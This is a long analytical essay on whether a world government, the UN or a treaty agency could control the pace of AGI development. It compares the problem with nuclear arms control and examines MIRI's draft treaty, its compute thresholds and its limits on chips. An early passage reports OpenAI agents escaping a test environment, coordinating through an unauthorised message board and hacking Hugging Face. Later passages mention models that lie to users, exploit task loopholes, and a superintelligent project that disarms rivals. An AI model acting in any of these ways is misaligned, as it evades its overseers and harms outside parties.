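# Could a World Government or International Body Manage the Pace of AGI Development? The Proposals, the UN's Record and the Comparison with Nuclear Arms Control

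## What it would mean to manage the pace of AGI, and how the UN works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than people at all intellectual work. Some people who think that either would be dangerous want a global authority to decide how fast anyone may build it. Their proposals include a democratic world government, a treaty agency with inspectors, and a single laboratory owned jointly by several governments. Others doubt that such a body could work, and would rely on national law, the companies and agreements between the leading powers. History is relevant to this dispute because states have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, above all nuclear weapons, and because the United Nations has a record as a world organisation going back to 1945.

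Neither definition has an agreed test, and a recent change in official US language has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. The word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But in September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so a White House paper about super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot. Some agencies have continued to write "AI".

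Slowing AI became a live political question in 2026 because of what AI systems had begun to do. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) traced the alarm to an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and to a run of hacks in which AI played, or may have played, a part. AI also helps to build its own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, though it cannot yet do so without people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the models of the developer Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In July a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of its test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board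 and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. The UN's scientific panel on AI described that episode in September, just as the General Assembly was opening. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements there, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Three levers on the pace

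Managing the pace means deciding, with the power to enforce it, how fast or how far AI capabilities may advance. This covers both a short delay and a halt, so people who use the same term can want very different things. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, not that training or technical progress halts. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argued that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not avert the danger, so the driver has to stop. An institution designed to enforce delays could tolerate some cheating, since gaining a few weeks would not defeat its purpose, but one designed to enforce a halt would have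 to restrain every capable party for as long as the danger lasted.

The phrase about enforcement excludes many arrangements that people call control. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Basu summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Such an accord may change how companies behave, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that changes its mind.

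An authority that did have the power could regulate the inputs to AI development, the abilities of finished models, or a developer's decision to go ahead.

Most proposals focus on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is attractive to regulate because anyone who knows the hardware can calculate it. Ten thousand chips that could each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A rule could forbid training runs above a set number of operations. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already restrict inputs by keeping certain AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, though they aim to hold back one country rather than the technology. The weakness of a compute cap is that it doesn't directly limit what a model can do. *International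 Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of what global bodies might do, cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Part of the fall comes from better methods, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year.

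A limit on capability directly targets what people fear. OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Testers can also measure what a model is able to do only once it is at least partly built, so a capability limit may not catch a dangerous model until after its maker has built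 it.

Governments could require developers to apply for a licence and wait for an answer, the kind of control they know best from medicines and aircraft. The nearest American measure is weaker because developers may decline to take part. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an order Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. If a licence were required only for release, a company could still use an unlicensed model internally to build the next one. Only permission before training, or a rule about internal use, would cover recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a rule about internal use, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve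 later ones.

An authority could combine the levers, for example by using training compute to decide which developers need a licence and capability tests to decide which of them get one.

### World government, treaty agency, forum

Proposals for "global governance of AI" are often vague about the kind of body involved. They can be sorted by whom the body's rules bind, who enforces those rules, and whether a member can leave.

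| | Whom its rules bind | Who enforces them | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Individuals, companies and states, directly | Its own courts and police | No, or only as its constitution allows |
| Treaty agency | The states that joined, on one task | Member states, acting on what the agency reports | Usually, after giving notice |
| Forum for talks | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, at little cost |

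If a company started a training run that broke the rules, a world government could order its directors to stop, and arrest them if they did not. A treaty agency could report that the company's home state was in breach, but would then depend on that state to act against the company, or on other states to press it to do so. A forum could put the matter on its agenda. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, is a forum of this kind.

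AI proposals that call for a treaty agency most often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA can count a country's uranium and announce that some is missing, but it has no force to seize any. States that accepted its inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave that treaty on three months' notice. Some bodies do not fit the table's categories neatly. Much European Union law, for example, binds companies and individuals directly, as a government's would, but national courts and police do most of the enforcing, and member states can leave, as the United Kingdom did.

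Ho and colleagues described four possible international bodies: a scientific commission modelled on the UN's climate panel, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. None of them would be a world government, and even the standard-setting organisation would bind states only as far as they agreed to it.

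### What the UN can and cannot order

The UN contains a forum, a body with binding powers and a family of treaty agencies, and people who ask whether "the UN" could control AI may mean any of them.

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of population. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and how much each member pays, but on most other subjects its resolutions are recommendations that states can legally ignore.

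The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, requires every member state to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and it allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Council could therefore in principle forbid a training run in Brazil, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could each veto a ban on their own. At the Council's first meeting on safety risks from advanced AI, in September 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation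 reported.

Specialised agencies do much of the UN's practical work. They include the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Each has its own founding treaty, governing body and budget, and neither the Assembly nor the Secretary-General can give it orders. The IAEA is slightly more separate from the UN, as an independent organisation that reports to both the Assembly and the Council.

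The UN cannot tax, so it depends on members' dues and voluntary contributions. The main penalty for not paying dues is losing the right to vote in the General Assembly, which applies once a state owes two full years' dues. The UN also has no standing army. The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements making troops available to the Security Council, but no state ever signed one, and governments instead lend peacekeepers for each mission. The Charter has no provision on withdrawal. Indonesia left in 1965 and returned the next year.

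### Why a limit on AGI is mainly a mutual restraint problem

The UN's record includes both the eradication of smallpox, which its admirers cite, and wars it failed to stop, which its critics cite. Whether either tells us anything about AGI depends on what kind of problem AGI is. The economist Scott Barrett studies global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country and that nobody can withhold from any of them. He classifies them by whose effort decides the result. Three of the examples below, asteroids, polio and climate change, appear in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the record of a talk by Barrett.

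Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, because one capable state can do it for everyone and would have reason to even if the others paid nothing. Eradicating polio is a weakest link problem, because the virus can spread again from whichever country does least to stop it. Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort. Every tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same, and a state that does nothing leaves the total higher but doesn't cancel other states' cuts. Keeping the air free of fallout from nuclear tests is a mutual restraint problem, which states can solve only if all those capable of an action, in this case testing, refrain from it.

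Some parts of AI safety are like deflecting an asteroid, in that one actor's success is enough. If one laboratory found a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, it could publish the method and everyone would gain. Guarding models against theft depends partly on the weakest link, because thieves will go to the least protected copy. But a limit on AGI would require the states that could build it to hold back or wait, and each of them has a motive to go ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post that argues for limits, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Ho and colleagues expected the geopolitical rewards of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it properly.

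Eradicating polio and limiting AGI both seem to require every country's cooperation, but they differ in which countries hold out. The last countries with polio are mostly poor or at war, want to be rid of it, and can use outside money and vaccine. The last country to accept a limit on AGI would probably be one of the strongest, able to comply but with a reason not to, so aid would not persuade it. Success against a disease therefore shows that states can pool effort for a shared goal, but it is weak evidence that the United States or China would give up an advantage.

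The AGI case is more hopeful in one respect, because a bargain among a few parties is easier to strike than one among the UN's 193 member states. The power to slow development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them, as Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. But the falling cost of training adds capable parties every year, which makes a bargain harder.

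Four questions make it possible to compare AGI with other things that states have tried to control.

1. *Must the great powers consent?* A vaccination campaign can go ahead while a great power looks on. A limit on AGI that left out the United States or China would leave out the developers that matter most.
2. *Can the others see cheating?* An underground nuclear explosion registers on seismographs in other countries. A training run takes place inside a building full of computers, and such buildings have many lawful uses.
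3. *Does one defector undo the whole?* For AGI the answer depends on the danger. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, one defector is enough. If the trouble is haste, partial restraint still helps, and Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.
4. *What does compliance cost?* States keep cheap promises more readily than expensive ones, and the cost may fall on some far more than on others.

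Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties shows how much cost can affect whether a treaty succeeds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a review of Barrett's work in Times Higher Education, attributes its success to massive gains in public health, modest costs to industrial countries, compensation to developing countries for switching, and trade sanctions that backed the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required more of countries and had weaker enforcement, and the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out.

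AGI is closer to Kyoto in how much countries would have to give up. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, also predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government that believes this will count every year of delay as a loss, even apart from any military advantage. The compensation that helped at Montreal would be hard to copy, because it paid poorer countries to switch to a substitute. AGI has no obvious substitute, and the countries that would have to hold back are the rich ones that usually pay.

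## The case for a democratic world government

Advocates of world government argue that because states have no authority above them, each must provide its own security, so they arm against one another. States may sign treaties to stop, but they know when they sign that any of them can later leave or cheat. The advocates conclude that where a single breach could be catastrophic, the rules need a government that can enforce them on both states and individuals.

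Scholars of international relations call the cycle of arming a "security dilemma". Two countries may want only to be left alone, but if one builds missiles for its defence, the other cannot be sure of the motive and builds more of its own. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up poorer and less safe. Wendt (2003) pointed out in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that the cycle also drives invention. A technological lead can win a war, so rivals must match each advance or risk defeat, and weapons grow more destructive over time.

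### Einstein, Russell and the bomb

The idea of a world government is centuries old, but Hiroshima made it urgent. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article that appeared in the Atlantic Monthly and in newspapers abroad, Einstein (1945) argued that the bomb had made an old problem more pressing rather than creating a new one: "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, wars are inevitable."

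Einstein proposed that the United States offer the secret of the bomb to a world government. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it by handing over all their military forces, which he thought would be easier because they were the only three great military powers. To ease Soviet distrust, the Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution. Smaller countries could join afterwards or stay out. The new government would control all military matters and could intervene in a country where a minority oppressed the majority. Einstein opposed giving the secret to the United Nations. He compared that to giving a prospective business partner half your money and hoping he doesn't set up a rival firm.

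Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but less than he feared another war. If states did not create a world government by agreement, he expected a war to end with one power dominating everyone else. He also rejected a gradual approach, because the American monopoly on the bomb would not last. The theologian Niebuhr (1945) explained in *The Atomic Issue* that it could not last because only a fraction of the procedure was secret and the underlying science had been well known for decades. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

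The plan was not very democratic. Three men, one from each great power, would have negotiated the constitution, and the Soviet Union would not have had to change how it was governed. Einstein also did not promise that the plan would end war. In a later article from 1947, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he wrote that no member should be free to secede and that civil war was therefore a risk. A world government that has to fight to keep its members may be better than nuclear war between states, but the people living through either could see little difference.

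The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons, and he was more willing to use force to get one. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept such an authority, threatening war if necessary. He reasoned that a war would be less terrible while only one side had the bomb than after both had it. His plan shows how an argument for common government can turn into an argument for a leading power to threaten its rival while it still has the advantage.

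In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn put the idea into legal form by redrafting the UN Charter article by article. Every country would disarm completely, under inspection and in stages over about a decade, while a standing UN force took over keeping the peace. The UN would raise its own revenue, and no state could veto its decisions or withdraw. Clark and Sohn limited its powers largely to preventing war. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the plan could take effect only if each of them agreed to give up its veto.

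### Wendt's prediction

Wendt went further than these reformers and argued that a world state will come about whether or not anyone sets out to build one. He guessed it would take 100 to 200 years. He defined a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state could meet this definition without a single army or president. National armies could enforce its decisions, and countries could keep control of their own culture, economy and local politics, but no country could go to war on its own authority.

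Wendt's explanation is partly that as weapons get more destructive, a single country becomes less able to protect its people, just as a single person in a lawless place cannot protect himself. But he conceded that this is not enough to produce a world state. Nuclear deterrence makes life among separate countries tolerable enough that they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. And people who would all be better off under a common government may still not trust one another enough to create it, because the protection that would make it safe to join would exist only once the government did.

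So he added a second force, which he took from the philosopher Hegel and called the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as having rights, and they resist orders that deny this. Wendt described five stages through which the struggle leads:

1. States treat one another as enemies with no rights.
2. States recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
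3. States settle their disputes without violence, but need not help a neighbour under attack.
4. States defend one another against any attacker, while each remains free to leave and rearm.
5. A world state makes the protection binding.

Wendt thought each of the first four stages was unstable because it leaves somebody exposed to violence. The great powers are the main obstacle, since they are the least exposed and have the most to lose. He expected them to give way as smaller states and armed groups acquired weapons that could hurt them.

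Wendt's most striking evidence is an estimate that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. Political units have merged on a vast scale, but much of this happened through conquest, and the number of states rose again in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that a world state is possible but not inevitable, since history can also move backward. Wendt's theory allows for temporary reversals, which makes it hard to say what would refute it. Even if he is right, a world state that arrives in the 2100s would come too late to manage the pace of AGI development if developers are roughly right about how soon they will build it.

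### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argued that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a tiny share of people would have done so and destroyed cities. Humanity avoided this only because nuclear bombs happen to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

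His argument can be set out as premises.

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that many actors will chase private gain, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
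3. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, and nobody knows how to change human motives enough.
4. The remaining general remedies are policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can bind any state.
5. Both take years to build, while a danger might give only days of warning, so it is risky to wait until the danger is plain.

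Bostrom used "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He called the first premise an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gave no verdict on whether the remedies are worth their dangers. The dangers of policing are easy to picture from his example, a camera and microphone around every person's neck, with software watching the feed. He estimated that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

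The fifth premise has the best historical support. The superpowers accepted for decades that a nuclear war could destroy them. They could have cut the risk by scrapping most of their weapons, but they managed only limited disarmament. The argument is weaker as a case for a *democratic* world government, because nothing in it requires democracy. Bostrom acknowledged that, in theory, one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would be enough. The case for democracy has to rest on other grounds, such as the danger of tyranny and people's right to a say in decisions that affect them.

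### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might one day give states an incentive to act destructively. The inventors of such a technology need not be malicious. Each government could prefer that nobody build it and still build it for fear that a rival will.

AI could also put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, saw a serious risk of a major biological attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. But for rivalry between states, he recommended an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI before the autocracies and keep those states in check, which is close to the opposite of world government.

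Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* attacked this part of the essay because Amodei never mentions the United Nations or discusses the security dilemma. It argued that if the United States builds AI weapons because it fears China, China will see a threat and build its own, so Amodei's alliance could help cause the war it was meant to deter. It added that autocracies endanger their own people, but a state threatens other countries only if it is aggressive. It wanted the United States to end its hostility to the UN, work with China and help the UN regulate technology effectively, which falls well short of a world government.

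The criticism is right that Amodei's plan could provoke the outcome it is meant to prevent, but the proposed remedy is less convincing. The UN could regulate AI only with American and Chinese support, which the two governments withhold partly because they distrust each other. Declaring China trustworthy doesn't solve this, because in a security dilemma each side needs assurances it can verify. Einstein opposed handing the bomb to the UN because of the same difficulty.

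A world government might also arise from AGI itself. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, considered what would happen if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. The first project to build it might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice. Einstein had warned of a government imposed by the victor of a war, but in this case there might be no war. The scenario depends on a very fast and concentrated jump in capability, which Forethought regarded as uncertain. Forethought preferred a coalition of democratic countries to global democracy, partly because it thought the United States was unlikely to give up so much power.

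### Can anyone build one?

The classic objection is that states cannot create a world state, however useful it would be. Hans Morgenthau, the leading American theorist of power politics, accepted in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that lasting peace needs a world state, but he argued that a state depends on a community that already exists. People obey laws they dislike, pay taxes that help strangers and accept losing a vote because they feel they belong together. The American colonies shared a language and institutions and had fought a war together before they adopted a constitution. The world of 1948 had no comparable community, and Morgenthau thought a constitution could not create one.

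World federalism, the movement for such a government, looked strong at the time. In October 1945 Einstein, the novelist Thomas Mann, a senator and a Supreme Court justice jointly called for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. The main American federalist group had nearly 50,000 members by 1949, and more than 100 members of the House of Representatives backed a resolution to make world federation an aim of US foreign policy. Then the Soviet bomb and the Korean War deepened the division between the blocs, and anticommunists treated world federalism as disloyal. Several state legislatures withdrew their endorsements, and by the early 1950s the movement had lost most of its influence.

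This history doesn't prove Morgenthau right, because nobody tried a world constitution. It counts more against the idea that fear will lead countries to form a world government. Einstein hoped that the bomb might intimidate humanity into bringing order to its affairs, but the movement collapsed just as both sides were acquiring hydrogen bombs. Governments responded to the fear by deterring each other. Scholars later took up world government again, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes, but no government has made it policy.

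European integration is the best reply to Morgenthau. In 1951, six years after the war, France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. These shared institutions came before any sense of being one European people, which, so far as it exists, grew up around them. Wendt wrote that the European Union was already close to being a regional state, and that a completed version covering the whole globe would be a world state.

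But Europe is weakest as a precedent for the powers that matter most here. Its founders tried to create a common army in the early 1950s, but the French parliament rejected the plan in 1954. The EU still cannot force a member to disarm or to stay. The founding members were also democracies under American military protection, with recent memories of a ruinous war. The United States and China have no such protector and no comparable shared memory. Europe's history shows that old enemies can build a community through institutions over decades, which is a serious answer to the claim that community must come first. It gives no reason to expect nuclear rivals to do the same in the time that AGI may allow.

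### What people say they want

Opponents often add that the public would never accept a world government. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this claim in online surveys of 42,469 people in 17 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States. The surveys ran between 2017 and 2021, with samples matched to each country's population by age, sex, region and, in most rounds, education. Respondents were randomly assigned to groups that read different descriptions. One group read only about "a world government". Some read about a democratic one, with elections or other ways for people to take part. Others read about one with power over global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, with all other powers left to national governments. Another group read about a version that combined the two. Respondents answered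 on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

| Version of world government | Support, each country counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Calling the world government democratic therefore raised support by about 19 percentage points, with each country weighted equally. Respondents were randomly assigned a description, so the wording must have caused the difference. The combined version won a majority in every country but one, with 75 to 82 per cent support in seven of them, including India, Kenya and South Korea. The lowest majority was 56 per cent, in Russia.

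The exception was the United States, where 55 per cent opposed even the combined version and 70 per cent opposed a world government with no details given. Nearly 31 per cent of Americans skipped the question, compared with 1 per cent or fewer in every other country except Britain, whose survey offered a "don't know" option. Ghassim and Pauli noted that other surveys had found American majorities for a "global democracy", so wording matters there too. Support tended to be lower in more powerful countries, which is a problem for a limit on AGI because it depends on the strongest of them.

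The results refute the idea that most of humanity strongly opposes world government. They are weaker evidence of whether people would support a real one. The questions did not mention taxes, foreign soldiers or being outvoted, which would dominate a referendum campaign. In an earlier five-country study, published by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Ghassim found that most people had never thought about global democracy until asked. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in the 17 countries did not regard present global governance as highly undemocratic. People who first considered the idea when a pollster asked, and who have no strong complaint about the present system, would put little pressure on a government that refused.

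### Governing the world or stopping one thing

Advocates usually want a world government to do much more than control a single technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes proponents who see it as the solution to war, poverty, financial crises, pandemics and climate change. Managing the pace of AGI development would require power over the chips, data centres and laboratories that could produce AGI, but not a world tax code or a common policy on poverty.

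Bostrom argued for something narrower than the phrase "world government" suggests. He wanted institutions that could solve the few coordination problems where failure would mean devastation, and wrote that they need not make states cooperate on "a host of other issues". The political theorist Daniel Deudney proposed something similar for nuclear weapons. Ghassim and Pauli describe his plan as a limited mutual restraint union that would deal only with the gravest threats to humanity's security and would not necessarily be democratic.

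The harder AGI is to build, the narrower such a body's remit could stay. As long as training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the body could monitor only large data centres. If training became cheap enough for a small group to do with ordinary equipment, the body would have to monitor far more people and machines, which would move it towards the surveillance in Bostrom's example.

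A narrow body would still have to deal with the United States and China. To stop an American or Chinese project against the will of its government, the body would need more force than that government has, which would give it the central power of a world state even if its charter mentioned only AI. It could instead rely on the two countries' consent, but either could withdraw.

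## The case for a treaty agency that caps or halts development

Advocates of a treaty agency acknowledge that nobody can force the United States and China to stop, so they look for limits that both governments would have reason to accept. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It drafts a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

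### Why its authors think only a halt is enough

Scher and colleagues start from how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts up to trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Companies have not managed to stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues doubt that these companies could control a superintelligence, and think that losing control of one would plausibly lead to human extinction.

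Their case does not require certainty about this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

A 10 per cent risk is a reason to act, but advocates of a halt need further claims to show that it is better than licensing or a short delay.

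1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a regulator could not tell a safe design from a dangerous one.
2. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments cannot plan to stop one step short of danger.
3. A rule on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. As Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explained, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its owner has no way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.
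4. A halt by one country buys little time. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, and that if both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

The first claim matters most because, if it is right, an honest licensing agency would have to refuse every application until somebody solved the problem, which would amount to a halt. If it is wrong, an agency could approve the safe systems, and a halt would give up their benefits unnecessarily.

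### A council of two governments

Under the draft, a technical body would carry out inspections and keep records day to day, and an Executive Council would control it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto any of the technical body's decisions. The Council could admit more members later. Other states that joined the treaty might take part in some of the Council's discussions, but they could not vote on the rules or on amendments.

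The boldest design for a global limit is therefore neither run by the UN nor democratic. India has more people than either Council member, but it would have to declare its data centres to a body in which it had no vote. Scher and colleagues argued that no limit can work without the two member governments, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

An earlier MIRI proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a different structure. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under the draft, a conference in which each state has one vote would set overall policy. An executive council would have fifteen members, the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that the conference elects. The council would decide by majority, with no veto.

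The choice between the two councils would matter most if one great power suspected the other of hiding a data centre. The fifteen-member council could send inspectors with eight votes. On the two-member council, the United States and China would each have to approve any inspection on its own soil, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the treaty would protect, and on the threat to abandon the deal. It is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing accepting the two-member council, but it could not formally establish that either had cheated unless the accused agreed.

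### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by their training compute.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
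| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |

A lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. Anyone can already download many of these models, so the agency could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much anyone could improve them.

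The ban would start at less compute than developers were already using to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. They chose compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do, and set the threshold low because they expected models of a given size to keep improving before the treaty took effect.

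The second set of rules covers chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. The agency would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

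The draft's third set of rules would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would have to pass laws against the prohibited research, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check compliance.

### What sixteen chips can do

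Some arithmetic shows how the chip limit and the compute limits fit together. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen of them at 50 per cent use perform

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

At that speed, the chips need 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> takes a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues gave times half as long because they assumed less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast. The same calculation gives these times for larger groups of chips.

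| Number of H100s | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

The largest group of chips that anyone could keep unmonitored could complete a training run large enough to need approval, but would take years to complete one large enough to be banned. A site with 100,000 chips could break the ban in an afternoon, so an annual inspection there would be useless.

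A cheat could try to evade the chip limit by splitting the work across many sites. Forty groups of sixteen chips, in separate buildings, would together reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five weeks if they could train one model over the internet without losing speed. Under the draft, they would count as a single illegal cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them.

Better algorithms would make the thresholds less effective over time, even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. The sixteen unmonitored chips could then train in two weeks a model that would take them four years now. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and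 at the top of that range the same hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months.

The agency could keep lowering the limits, but it would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as thresholds fall. Choosing a different starting limit would not avoid the problem. The proposals they reviewed put the ban at anything from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and algorithms that improve threefold a year would make up that thousandfold difference in just over six years.

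This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that verifying compliance with a research ban seemed difficult and was one of the plan's weak points.

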